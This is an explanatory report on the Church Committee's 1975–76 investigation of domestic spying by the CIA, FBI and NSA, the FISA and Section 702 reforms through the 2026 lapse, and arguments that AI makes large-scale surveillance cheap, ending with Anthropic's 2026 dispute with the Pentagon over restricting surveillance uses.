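# The Church Committee as a Precedent for Overseeing AI-Enabled State Surveillance

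## What the Church Committee investigated and found, 1975–76

The Church Committee was a select committee of the United States Senate, a type of committee set up for a particular task, usually with its own staff and the power to compel evidence. In 1975 and 1976, under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, it investigated the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. It documented decades of spying on Americans, many of whom had broken no law. Its work led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and to permanent intelligence committees in both houses of Congress. People still cite the committee in debates about AI-enabled surveillance, the use of AI to read, combine or draw conclusions from data about people at a scale human analysts could not manage. Some see it as a warning, because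 the agencies it investigated had much weaker tools, and others see it as a model for uncovering what agencies do and setting limits on it.

### How the inquiry came about

In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, an Army intelligence officer, disclosed that the Army was spying on civilians inside the United States, and Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina began to investigate. In March 1971 burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies to newspapers. One document contained the unexplained word COINTELPRO, and the NBC correspondent Carl Stern sued the FBI to learn what it meant. Serving on the Senate's Watergate committee convinced Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, that Congress had to examine the CIA and the FBI, which it had never done closely.

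On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had run a large illegal operation against the antiwar movement and other dissidents. President Gerald Ford responded on January 4, 1975, by creating the Commission on CIA Activities within the United States, known as the Rockefeller Commission after its chairman, the vice president. The Senate wanted its own inquiry. Several committees shared oversight of intelligence, and some of their chairmen preferred to hear little. The Senate's history page, *Church Committee Created*, says that when the CIA's director offered in 1973 to brief John Stennis, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, on a major operation, Stennis said "I don't want to know" and told him to go ahead with it.

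The Senate voted 82 to 4 to create the committee on January 27, 1975. Its sponsor, John Pastore of Rhode Island, took care to say in the debate that the country could not survive without the FBI and the CIA, and that he wanted to find the abuses, stop them and restore public confidence (Congressional Record, 1975). The Republicans had already picked their members, which Pastore took as a sign of consent and John Tower of Texas called "acceptance of the inevitable."

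### How the committee worked

Six Democrats and five Republicans sat on the committee. Church's Democratic colleagues were Philip Hart of Michigan, Walter Mondale of Minnesota, Walter Huddleston of Kentucky, Robert Morgan of North Carolina and Gary Hart of Colorado. Tower became vice chairman, and the other Republicans were Baker, Barry Goldwater of Arizona, Charles Mathias of Maryland and Richard Schweiker of Pennsylvania. The committee hired about 150 staff.

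*Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), Book II of the Church Committee's final report, records 126 full committee meetings, some 800 witnesses and about 110,000 pages of documents. About 250 witnesses testified under oath behind closed doors and 50 in public; the rest gave interviews. *Frank Church and the Church Committee*, a profile by the Levin Center, a law school center on congressional oversight, lists 14 reports and 40 subcommittee hearings. Those "hearings" were drafting sessions. Church's letter of transmittal mentions over 40 subcommittee meetings devoted to writing the final report.

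The committee could subpoena witnesses and papers, but its staff first had to know what to ask for. In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider (1999) recalled that he and many of the others who joined were unfamiliar with foreign intelligence. He was assigned to investigate the NSA, and the search for one of its programs, SHAMROCK, shows how the committee bargained with the Ford administration. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a chapter of Book III, traces the search from May 1975, when the staff found an allusion to the copying of telegrams in papers from the Rockefeller Commission. They asked the NSA about it in June and got no confirmation. In July the agency replied that the matter was so sensitive that it would tell only Church and Tower. It gave its first detailed account in September, after newspapers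 had printed parts of the story.

Ford decided that an official could testify publicly about the NSA's watch lists "in a carefully controlled manner" but could not describe SHAMROCK, according to a White House memorandum of October 28, 1975. Church himself read the committee's report on SHAMROCK into the public record on November 6. That report was incomplete. In March 1976, when the committee's NSA chapter was about to go to press, the Defense Department told the committee that the NSA had "discovered" another file, which a lower-level employee had been holding.

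The senators still described the agencies' cooperation as generally good, if slow. But the Church Committee concluded that "top level briefings do not adequately describe the realities" and that oversight could not work without regular access to the agencies' working papers.

### How bipartisan it was

The Levin Center also states that all 14 reports had bipartisan support, but members agreed more on the facts than on the remedies. The chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, and the minority counsel, Curtis Smothers, presented the findings on the FBI together at a Church Committee hearing in November 1975, and Church wrote that the members unanimously agreed that no one party, administration or man had produced the problem. But Tower, Baker and Goldwater attached a joint statement to Book II in which they declined to endorse its findings and recommendations in full, and Tower refused to sign the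 final report. Goldwater did not sign it either, according to *On the Separation of Church and State*, a hostile commentary of the time. Mathias and Schweiker did not join the three.

Tower accepted that the abuses were "well documented" but thought the committee's 183 recommendations were an overreaction. One of them would have allowed electronic surveillance of an American suspected of working for a foreign power only where a specific criminal statute applied. The majority conceded that the espionage laws did not cover modern forms of spying, and Tower thought this left a dangerous gap. He preferred the attorney general's plan, which would have required a judge's warrant and a certificate that hostile foreign intelligence was involved. He also opposed fixed time limits on the use of informants.

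Baker's criticism was milder. He called the inquiry responsible and thorough, but he thought the committee had used up part of its year investigating assassination plots against foreign leaders and had not studied informants, wiretapping or counterintelligence closely enough to recommend permanent rules.

### The domestic programs

The figures below are set side by side to show the scale of the collection. They come from Book II of the Church Committee's report, except those for the watch lists, which come from the NSA chapter of Book III.

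| Activity | Agency and years | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic intelligence files | FBI, total as of 1975 | Over 500,000 at headquarters, 65,000 of them opened in 1972 |
| Mail opening | FBI, 1940–66 | At least 130,000 letters, in eight cities |
| Mail opening | CIA, 1953–73 | Nearly 250,000 letters; an index of nearly 1.5 million names |
| CHAOS | CIA, 1967–73 | Some 300,000 people indexed; files on about 7,200 Americans and over 100 groups |
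| Files on civilians | Army, mid-1960s to 1971 | An estimated 100,000 Americans |
| Watch lists on civil disturbances (MINARET) | NSA, 1967–73 | About 1,200 American names; about 2,000 reports |

Under COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program," the FBI went beyond watching domestic political groups and secretly worked to disrupt and discredit them from 1956 to 1971. Its five sets of targets were the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, black nationalist groups and the New Left (the student and antiwar movement of the 1960s). The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists maintaining "the existing social and political order" among the program's purposes.

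The FBI got most of its domestic intelligence from people. In a sample of its cases, 83 percent involved informants and 5 percent involved electronic surveillance. Agents used what they learned to harm their targets. They wrote anonymously to employers to get people fired and to spouses to break up marriages, and they falsely labeled members of violent groups as informers, which exposed them to attack. In one anonymous letter, they told the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers had "a hit out for you," hoping that he would retaliate.

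The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr., the subject of a separate committee staff report, also moved from suspicion to intelligence collection to attack. In August 1963 the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division judged that Communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement had been an "obvious failure." Days later, after King's speech at the March on Washington, the same division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country." In January 1964 the Bureau decided to take King "off his pedestal" and promote a replacement of its choosing.

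FBI agents tapped Martin Luther King Jr.'s telephone and hid microphones in his hotel rooms, looking for material about his private life. They used what they gathered to discredit him with members of the administration, congressional leaders, foreign heads of state, churches, universities and the press. They also mailed him a tape from the hotel microphones, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. By early 1968 headquarters was justifying the effort by saying that King might one day abandon nonviolence, and the Church Committee concluded that the FBI had set out to destroy him as insurance against that possibility.

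The figures of 204 burglaries and 1,300 informants, often cited in accounts of COINTELPRO, appear to come from a 1986 court ruling about the Socialist Workers Party alone. The committee itself said, less precisely, that the FBI and the CIA carried out hundreds of break-ins during the 1960s.

CIA officers opened and photographed letters to and from the Soviet Union and other communist countries and indexed the names they found. They shared copies with the FBI, which kept accepting them after it stopped opening mail itself in 1966. One letter the CIA intercepted was addressed to Richard Nixon during his 1968 campaign. In 1970 the heads of both agencies signed a paper for Nixon, by then president, that correctly described mail opening as illegal, falsely stated that it had ended, and proposed to resume it. Nixon agreed, then withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening mail.

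CHAOS was the CIA's search for foreign influence behind American dissent. The agency asked the NSA for material on Americans active in antiwar, student or black militant circles who had "some foreign connection." Attending an international conference counted as such a connection. The still-cited figure of 10,000 Americans under CHAOS comes from Hersh's December 1974 reporting, not from the committee.

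**SHAMROCK.** During the Second World War, military censors had access to every international telegram. In August 1945, as that arrangement was ending, Army representatives went to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages. An official at ITT refused. Western Union agreed, provided the attorney general did not rule the scheme illegal, and the Army's men went back to ITT to suggest that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT and RCA both came in, although the companies' lawyers advised against it. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, and in 1948 his office tried and failed to get Congress to legalize the practice. (Book II dates SHAMROCK from 1947; the more detailed Church Committee chapter on the NSA has August 1945.)

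RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic, including Americans' telegrams. At first staff sorted the paper tapes and microfilm by hand, and the volume probably kept them from selecting messages by content. By 1964 RCA had moved to magnetic tape, and the NSA could sort its messages electronically and pick out the telegrams of people on its watch lists. The agency estimated that in the last two or three years of the program its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies never asked what happened to their customers' messages, and the NSA never told them. The NSA obtained no warrants. The defense secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, after the committee had begun its work.

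MINARET was an NSA program that used watch lists, the words and names analysts used to pick messages from intercepted traffic. Americans' names first appeared on the lists in the early 1960s, for limited purposes such as tracking business with Cuba and protecting the president. In October 1967 the Army's intelligence chief asked the NSA for any sign that foreign governments were influencing "peace" and "Black Power" groups. The FBI then submitted about 950 names, the Secret Service about 180, and the CIA and the military smaller numbers. According to the Levin Center, Church and Baker were also on the watch list.

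Analysts could pull any message to, from or mentioning a person on the lists, so the surveillance extended well beyond the people listed. The NSA picked up messages about a peace concert and one that mentioned a senator's wife. The agency also took unusual care to hide its role. The 1969 charter that named the program MINARET told staff to leave the agency's name off the reports and to keep the reports out of the normal filing system.

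The Church Committee found no evidence that domestic dissidents had significant foreign support or were under significant foreign control. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, testified that the agency's monitoring had helped prevent a major terrorist act in the United States, but an FBI official who had received the reports said that submitting names had produced very little of value. Allen suspended the reports in 1973. Attorney General Elliot Richardson then told him that the lists were legally questionable, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on national security grounds. But no statute forbade the practice, and the committee pointed out that a later administration could resume it.

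### What the committee thought had gone wrong

The senators traced the abuses to more than a few rogue officials. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had let agencies handle political intelligence, and some had asked for it. Part of the trouble was that no law clearly set out what the agencies could do. The NSA had only executive directives and no statutory charter, the FBI had no statutory charter for its domestic intelligence work, and the CIA's charter was vague. Officials relied instead on terms such as "subversive" and "foreign intelligence," which they interpreted more broadly as their worries changed.

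With no fixed limit on surveillance, the number of targets grew. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organization, for more than 25 years to see whether it had Communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that it tended to avoid them. Tom Charles Huston, the Nixon aide who drew up a 1970 plan to expand illegal surveillance, described to the committee how attention moved from the person with a bomb to the person with a picket sign, and then to the person with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

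Secrecy made it hard for victims to challenge the agencies in court. The government had carried out earlier repressions, such as the prosecutions under the Sedition Act of 1798 and the internment of Japanese Americans, in the open, and the victims could at least sue or defend themselves before a judge. A person whose marriage ended after an anonymous letter from the FBI did not know whom to sue. The Church Committee found that senior officials who knew or suspected that something was wrong "often responded with silence or approval." Congress rarely asked how the agencies spent their money, and few cases reached a judge. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years, testified that he had never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful.

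The Church Committee also doubted that the sweeping programs had made the country much safer. Congress's auditors estimated that of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, only 1.3 percent led to conviction and about 2 percent gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or not. The FBI replied that it was unfair to count investigations of individuals and leave out those of groups. It also had real successes, including an informant's warning of a plan to ambush police officers, and the committee accepted that narrow, well-controlled investigations of terrorists and foreign spies were necessary. The senators said they had picked problem cases to study, so their record is strong evidence of how abuse happened but much weaker evidence of what share of all intelligence work was abusive.

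### "No place to hide"

Church gave his best-known warning before most of the committee's findings were public. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on August 17, 1975, he described, without naming the NSA, technology that let the government monitor messages sent through the air. He said the country needed this capability to watch its enemies abroad, but a government could turn it on Americans at any time, and then "there would be no place to hide." He also argued that if a dictator ever took charge, people would be unable to organize resistance, because the government could find out however privately they did it.

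Church was describing the NSA's capacity for surveillance and what a future government might do with it. When he spoke, the agency had not yet given his committee its account of SHAMROCK. The committee never found that the NSA was listening to everyone, but it did find from the watch lists that officials had already used a system built for foreign targets against Americans whose politics worried them.

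In a passage that the Levin Center reprints, Church asked Congress to make sure that every agency possessing the surveillance technology would "operate within the law and under proper supervision." He did not ask Congress to dismantle the technology.

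## The reforms that followed and how they held up, 1976–2026

Between 1976 and 1981 three presidents, an attorney general and Congress gave the intelligence agencies most of the rules they still work under. Only some are statutes. The rest are executive orders and guidelines, which presidents and attorneys general can rewrite without congressional approval, and several have done so.

### Executive orders and FBI guidelines

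In February 1976, before the Church Committee had finished, Gerald Ford signed Executive Order 11905, which banned political assassination, restricted what the CIA could do inside the United States and created a small board to receive reports of questionable activities. Jimmy Carter replaced the order in 1978, and Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's in 1981 with Executive Order 12333, which remains in force with amendments.

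In 1976 Edward Levi, Ford's attorney general, issued guidelines that allowed FBI agents to open a full domestic security investigation only if specific facts suggested that a person or group was, or might be, involved in violence that broke federal law. Congress considered a statutory charter for the Bureau but never passed one, so later attorneys general could loosen Levi's rules, as John Ashcroft did in 2002. In 2008 Michael Mukasey introduced "assessments," a type of inquiry in which agents can use informants without any facts that point to a crime. Congress has never required a warrant to use an informant, although informants were the FBI's main source in the cases the Church Committee studied.

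### The permanent committees

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, and the House followed with its own committee in 1977. Both authorize the intelligence agencies' programs each year and question officials in closed session, which requires knowing what the agencies are doing. Carter's 1978 order told agency heads to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed," and the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 made that a legal duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* lists what agencies must report: significant activities they are planning, illegal activities, serious failures, and anything else the committees request.

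The 1980 act allowed a president who judged a covert operation too urgent for advance notice to tell the committees afterward "in a timely fashion," but it set no deadline. Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in January 1986, and the committees didn't learn of them until November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. Congress responded in 1989 by giving the CIA a Senate-confirmed inspector general who must keep the committees informed.

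In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional." Many members of Congress did not know the subject well, and too many committees shared the work. The Senate then dropped its eight-year limit on serving on its intelligence committee. Congress did not take up the commission's bolder proposals to merge the House and Senate intelligence committees or give them direct control of the agencies' funding.

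### How a FISA application works

Congress passed FISA in 1978. Under the law, FBI agents who suspect an American of spying for a foreign government need an order from the FISA court to tap his phone in the United States, except in an emergency. The court consists of eleven federal district judges chosen by the chief justice.

An official swears to the application and the attorney general approves it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must identify or describe the target, give the facts that make him an agent of a foreign power, and show that he is using the phone line to be monitored or is about to. It must also state what kinds of communications the government wants and for how long, and propose rules for handling Americans' information. A judge reviews the application with only the government present and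 must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

In an ordinary criminal case, a judge needs probable cause of a crime to approve a wiretap. For FISA, Congress chose a standard between the Church Committee's proposal and the looser one John Tower preferred. An American's secret intelligence gathering can justify surveillance if it involves, or may involve, a crime. The judge may not approve surveillance based solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speeches or protests.

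The order covers the named target and phone, usually for up to 90 days when the target is an American. The government can ask for a renewal, and the order can direct the phone company to help. Agents must then follow "minimization" procedures, which limit what they keep and share. If the target talks to his sister, for example, an intelligence report would normally call her "a U.S. person" and leave out her name, unless readers need it to understand the intelligence. Another agency can ask for the name but has to explain why.

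The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimates that individual orders of this kind covered 606 targets in 2025. Forty-nine of them were US persons, a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and some organizations. Most targets never find out. That year, the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information.

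The court sometimes refuses applications. In January 2025 a judge denied an FBI application to use a classified technique because the Bureau had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or device the Bureau wanted to monitor. But a judge who hears only the government's side depends on the government's honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Since 2024 the government has had to certify that its applications are complete and include evidence that favors the target.

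### What FISA left out

FISA applies to "electronic surveillance," and the 1978 act defines this as four things:

- intercepting the communications of a particular, known American who is in the United States;
- tapping a wire inside the country to get messages to or from someone there;
- intercepting radio communications when everyone involved is in the country;
- using a device such as a hidden microphone in the country, where police would need a warrant.

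This left the NSA free to intercept international calls carried by satellite, as long as it was not targeting a particular American in the United States. It also left out most collection abroad, which falls under Executive Order 12333. The attorney general approves the procedures for that collection, and no judge reviews them. It can still pick up Americans' messages, because Americans write to friends and colleagues overseas.

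FISA also focuses on collection. Its minimization rules limit what analysts can keep and share, but the original act contained little about how they could search or combine data they already held.

Commercially available information is outside the scheme because an agency that buys phone locations from a data broker intercepts nothing, installs no device and compels no one to hand over records. The broker already has the data, often from phone apps, and sells it to the agency as it would to an advertiser. A 1986 law restricts when phone and internet companies can give customers' records to the government, but it does not cover most brokers because they do not carry anyone's messages.

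In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. That case was about records the police had demanded, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought.

### From the warrantless program to Section 702

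In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without FISA court orders when it suspected one party had ties to al-Qaeda. The agency also began collecting Americans' call records in bulk. FISA was supposed to be the only legal way to conduct such surveillance inside the country, but the administration argued that the president's wartime powers overrode it. Only a few members of Congress knew about the program until the *New York Times* revealed part of it in December 2005.

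Congress responded by changing the law. The government had complained that foreigners' email was now often stored on American companies' servers, and that getting it could require an individual order even though the person had no rights under the US Constitution. Section 702, passed in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners abroad. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court a certification describing the categories of intelligence they want and the procedures analysts will follow. A judge reviews both but does not approve individual targets. Analysts choose the targets and record their reasons, and the companies must provide the messages.

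In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that showed how much surveillance the agencies were conducting and the FISA court was allowing. One was a court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over records of its customers' calls every day, under a provision meant for business records. Others described collection under Section 702 from companies such as Google and Facebook. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records and told the court to appoint outside lawyers in cases that raised significant new legal questions, but it left Section 702 in place.

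### Searches for Americans

When Americans write to Section 702 targets, the agencies collect those messages too, and can then search the collected data for a particular American by name, phone number or email address. The government argues that these US-person queries collect nothing new, since it already holds the data lawfully. Critics answer that the queries let an FBI agent read an American's private messages without showing a judge any reason to suspect that person.

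FBI agents have misused the searches. A FISA court opinion released in May 2023 described one search that covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and others aimed at people arrested during the protests of mid-2020. In 2024 Congress required agents to justify each US-person query in writing and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. It also banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212.

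The figures below, all from ODNI, show how the number of targets and the number of searches have moved since then.

| Year | Section 702 targets | FBI US-person search terms | CIA, NSA and National Counterterrorism Center terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's years run from December to November. Its figure for 2022 was 119,383, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, so the fall began before the 2024 law. The figures count each search term once, however many times agents use it, and one person can account for several terms. They can also include terms that don't belong to Americans, because if the FBI runs a batch of 50 terms and one belongs to an American, it counts all 50.

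These quirks are unlikely to explain such a large drop, which ODNI attributes mostly to tighter controls and more cautious agents. In 2025 the FBI classed 3,934 of its search terms as relating to people under investigation and 786 as mainly intended to protect the person searched for, such as the victim of a foreign hacking attempt.

In February 2025 a federal district court ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the government generally needs a warrant for each of these searches. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes it as the first court to reach that conclusion. The case went to an appeals court, and the debate over a warrant requirement returned to Congress as Section 702 was about to expire.

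### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, which forces a new vote every few years. The 2024 law ran until April 20, 2026. That month, Republicans concerned about privacy helped defeat five-year and 18-month extensions, and Congress passed stopgaps instead. The House approved the second stopgap, which lasted 45 days, by 261 to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to support any extension while he was in line for the job. Trump also tied his support to an election bill, according to *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026), by the trade association ASA. On June 11 the House rejected an extension by 198 to 218, according to Miller's *Congress Fails to Renew FISA Section 702, Creating Surveillance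 Uncertainty* (2026). All of Title VII of FISA, which contains Section 702, expired the next day.

The vote did not halt new surveillance, although Miller wrote that it did. Under the law's transition rules, any order or certification already in effect continues until its own expiry date, as do the instructions to companies based on it. The FISA court had approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that opposes renewal without stronger privacy protections. Collection can therefore continue until March 2027. The court accepted similar wording in 2008, when a company challenged an order issued under a temporary law that had since expired.

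The Congressional Research Service explains that after that date, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target. It had nearly 350,000 Section 702 targets in 2025, so it could not run a program close to the present one that way. A few days before the lapse, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would return part of the program to the kind of authority FISA was meant to replace.

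The lapse also removed Title VII's requirement for a court order to target an American abroad. Executive Order 12333 still requires the attorney general's approval.

Since the midterm elections, supporters of Section 702 have tried to revive it before the new Congress sits in January 2027. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wants to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, explained the hurry by saying that in the next Congress "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, also favors renewal now.

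Wyden opposes renewing Section 702 without major reforms. He said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to getting them. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress to object to using the defense bill for the renewal. Negotiators had not decided by November 18 whether to include it, and the question was still open in the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4.

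### The privacy board

After September 11 Congress also created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that reviews counterterrorism programs and has access to classified material. It needs three members to act. In January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. Travis LeBlanc, one of the removed members, explained in a discussion published by Just Security that Williams could issue statements in her own name but could not issue reports from the board.

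LeBlanc and another former member, Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, although the law does not expressly stop a president from firing members (Nextgov/FCW, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). An appeals court suspended that ruling, then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. On June 29, 2026, the Court held that he could, in a decision that Propp and Swire describe as overruling a 1935 precedent. The privacy board's former members now have a harder case, because the president could fire the commission's members despite their explicit protection from dismissal, which the board's members lacked.

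The board's staff have kept working. In a 2026 report listed on PCLOB's news page, *Events and Press*, they described Section 702 as one of the country's most valuable tools and concluded that the recent reforms were helping privacy. They have also been critical, finding in another report that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor. But nobody outside the president's control now has to approve their findings.

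### Did the reforms contribute to September 11?

On September 11, 2001, James Baker, a former secretary of state, said the Church hearings had led the United States to disarm its intelligence services. The best evidence for this view is "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigators. FISA surveillance had to be for the purpose of gathering foreign intelligence, and Justice Department lawyers worried that judges would think prosecutors were using it to avoid ordinary warrants. So in 1995 the department restricted contact between the two sides. In August 2001 an FBI agent on a criminal case asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers, and headquarters told him the rules did not allow it.

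The 9/11 Commission found that officials had misunderstood the 1995 procedures for sharing intelligence with criminal investigators and applied them too broadly. In 2002 the court that hears FISA appeals concluded that the 1978 act had never required the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, held an American visa, but it did not put him on a watch list until August 2001. FISA did make some officials too cautious, and their caution did harm, but the case that the law itself kept them from finding Mihdhar is much weaker.

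The agencies still collected a great deal under FISA as later amended. The HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), from the House intelligence committee's Democrats, says Section 702 contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily briefing. That figure is good evidence that the program is useful, but it does not show how many articles could not have been written without it, or how much the searches for Americans added.

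### Did they make mass surveillance look lawful?

Civil liberties advocates complain that the reforms gave the agencies legal cover. President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance program bypassed FISA, and Congress then changed FISA to allow much of what the program had done. The FISA court, created to keep surveillance narrow, approved the collection of nearly everyone's phone records. Members of the intelligence committees knew about the phone records program but could not discuss it in public.

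Defenders reply that the court and the committees, which didn't exist when the NSA was copying telegrams, have forced real changes. In 2009 a FISA judge restricted the NSA's access to the phone records after the agency admitted breaking the rules for searching them. In 2011 another judge found part of the NSA's Section 702 collection unconstitutional, and the agency had to change its procedures. In February 2025 the court refused to approve a new certification for drug trafficking until the NSA and CIA tightened their rules on Americans' information. The fall in FBI searches also followed years of pressure from judges and Congress.

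The critics have a stronger case about secrecy. The FISA court first approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006 and kept renewing it for seven years, and the public saw an order only because Snowden leaked one.

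## Why AI is said to make the committee's warning more urgent, 2023–26

Most of the rules made since the 1970s govern what the agencies may collect. The need for a person to read what they collected was a second, unwritten limit. Several writers now argue that AI is removing that limit.

### The need for human readers

The security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished surveillance from spying in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (December 2023). A private detective who puts a woman under surveillance reports where she went, whom she talked to and what she bought, while one who spies on her hides a microphone and reports what she said. The internet made surveillance cheap because using a phone or credit card creates a record, which companies keep. Spying stayed expensive because someone still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

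AI systems can now summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. Schneier expects governments to use them to find out who has discussed a subject in the past month or who is planning to attend a protest. If the recordings are kept, officials can also search old conversations, including for people nobody suspected at the time.

In January 2026, Schneier repeated the argument with few changes in *AI and Spying*, an article for a law journal. He still wrote that AI was "about to" change spying, and most of his evidence is about what commercial tools can do.

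Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that AI also makes ordinary surveillance data more revealing. In an example from *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), an AI system could infer that a man belongs to a mosque from his visits to its website, his reactions to its social media posts and the location of his phone during services, without anyone listening to what he says. Before smartphones, Guariglia said, many protections "relied on the high cost of surveillance," since following one person took a lot of work and no one could reconstruct where that person had been the year before.

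Neither man mentions the Church Committee, but its findings fit their argument fairly well. SHAMROCK became much more useful for watching particular Americans once a computer could sort the telegrams, and FBI agents had to recruit and manage every informant they relied on.

However, labor costs never protected the people officials most wanted to harm. The FBI found enough staff to follow Martin Luther King Jr. from hotel to hotel. AI would make the biggest difference for people who were never important enough to justify an agent's time.

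### What reading everything would cost

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of mass surveillance in a March 2026 essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He assumed that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that an AI model processes one frame from each every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera per year. He also assumed 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which AI companies measure and charge for data) and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. One camera then costs about $315 a year and all of them about $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. He expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, so the same job would cost about $300 million two years later.

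The number of cameras is uncertain. A court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google, quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, puts it at about 70 million in 2018. At Patel's price, that many cameras would cost $22 billion a year.

Patel did not apply his price to SHAMROCK, but it can be used to estimate the cost of reading the program's telegrams with AI. In the program's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. Assuming 200 tokens per telegram, that is 30 million tokens, which a model could read for $3 a month. The companies handed over many more telegrams than the analysts reviewed, but even a hundred times as many would cost only $300 a month. Text is so much cheaper to process than video that the cost would hardly restrain an agency.

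Both sums cover only the cost of putting data into a model. They leave out the cost of moving and storing the footage, as well as the work of getting access to the data, which for cameras means dealing with many private owners. They also leave out the model's mistakes. Patel's cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day, so a model that raised a false alarm on one frame in a million would raise 864,000 false alarms a day. Someone would have to check every alarm and then decide what to do about the real ones.

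An agency could avoid that labor by not checking an AI system's conclusions. Guariglia's other main concern was that officials short of time would "rubber-stamp" them, and that secrecy would keep the public and Congress from learning of the errors.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of whether the government should have AI for surveillance led to a contract dispute. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed work such as analyzing foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin described these limits as purely contractual in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could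 not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on its AI model, Claude, and allow "all lawful uses." The company gave up most but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

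On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use." At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

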